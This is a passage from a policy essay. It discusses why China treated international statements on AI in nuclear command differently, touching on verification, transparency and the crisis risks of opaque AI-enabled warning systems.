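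This explanation fits the Seoul Blueprint less well, since endorsing it did not require a state to report anything. France, Britain and Pakistan also protect the details of their nuclear command, and all three endorsed the Blueprint. China may be more sensitive than they are because American officials had been pressing it for transparency since 2023. According to Kulacki, one of them complained after the November 2023 talks that Washington had learned nothing new. Even a voluntary promise could have given the Americans another opportunity to ask questions.

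None of the texts includes verification, so it does not explain why China treated them differently. Sullivan says in Mint that one AI model can serve both scientific research and lethal weapons, so inspectors would struggle to tell which use they were seeing. The absence of inspections probably made the Lima statement easier for China to accept. Without inspections, outsiders also cannot tell whether China gave anything up by making the promise, because they cannot see what its warning and command systems already do.

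Some Chinese experts see a danger in the same opacity. According to Saalman, Lu Chuanying, former head of a Chinese research centre on cyberspace governance, has argued that a lack of transparency in AI-enabled nuclear control systems complicates decisions and would create doubts about those systems in an emergency. Yuan cites Chinese analysts who argue that neither country can reliably predict what the other's AI will recommend or do, which would make a crisis harder to control. The secrecy that protects China's missiles from a first strike could therefore also make it harder for Washington to tell a Chinese false alarm from preparations for an attack.
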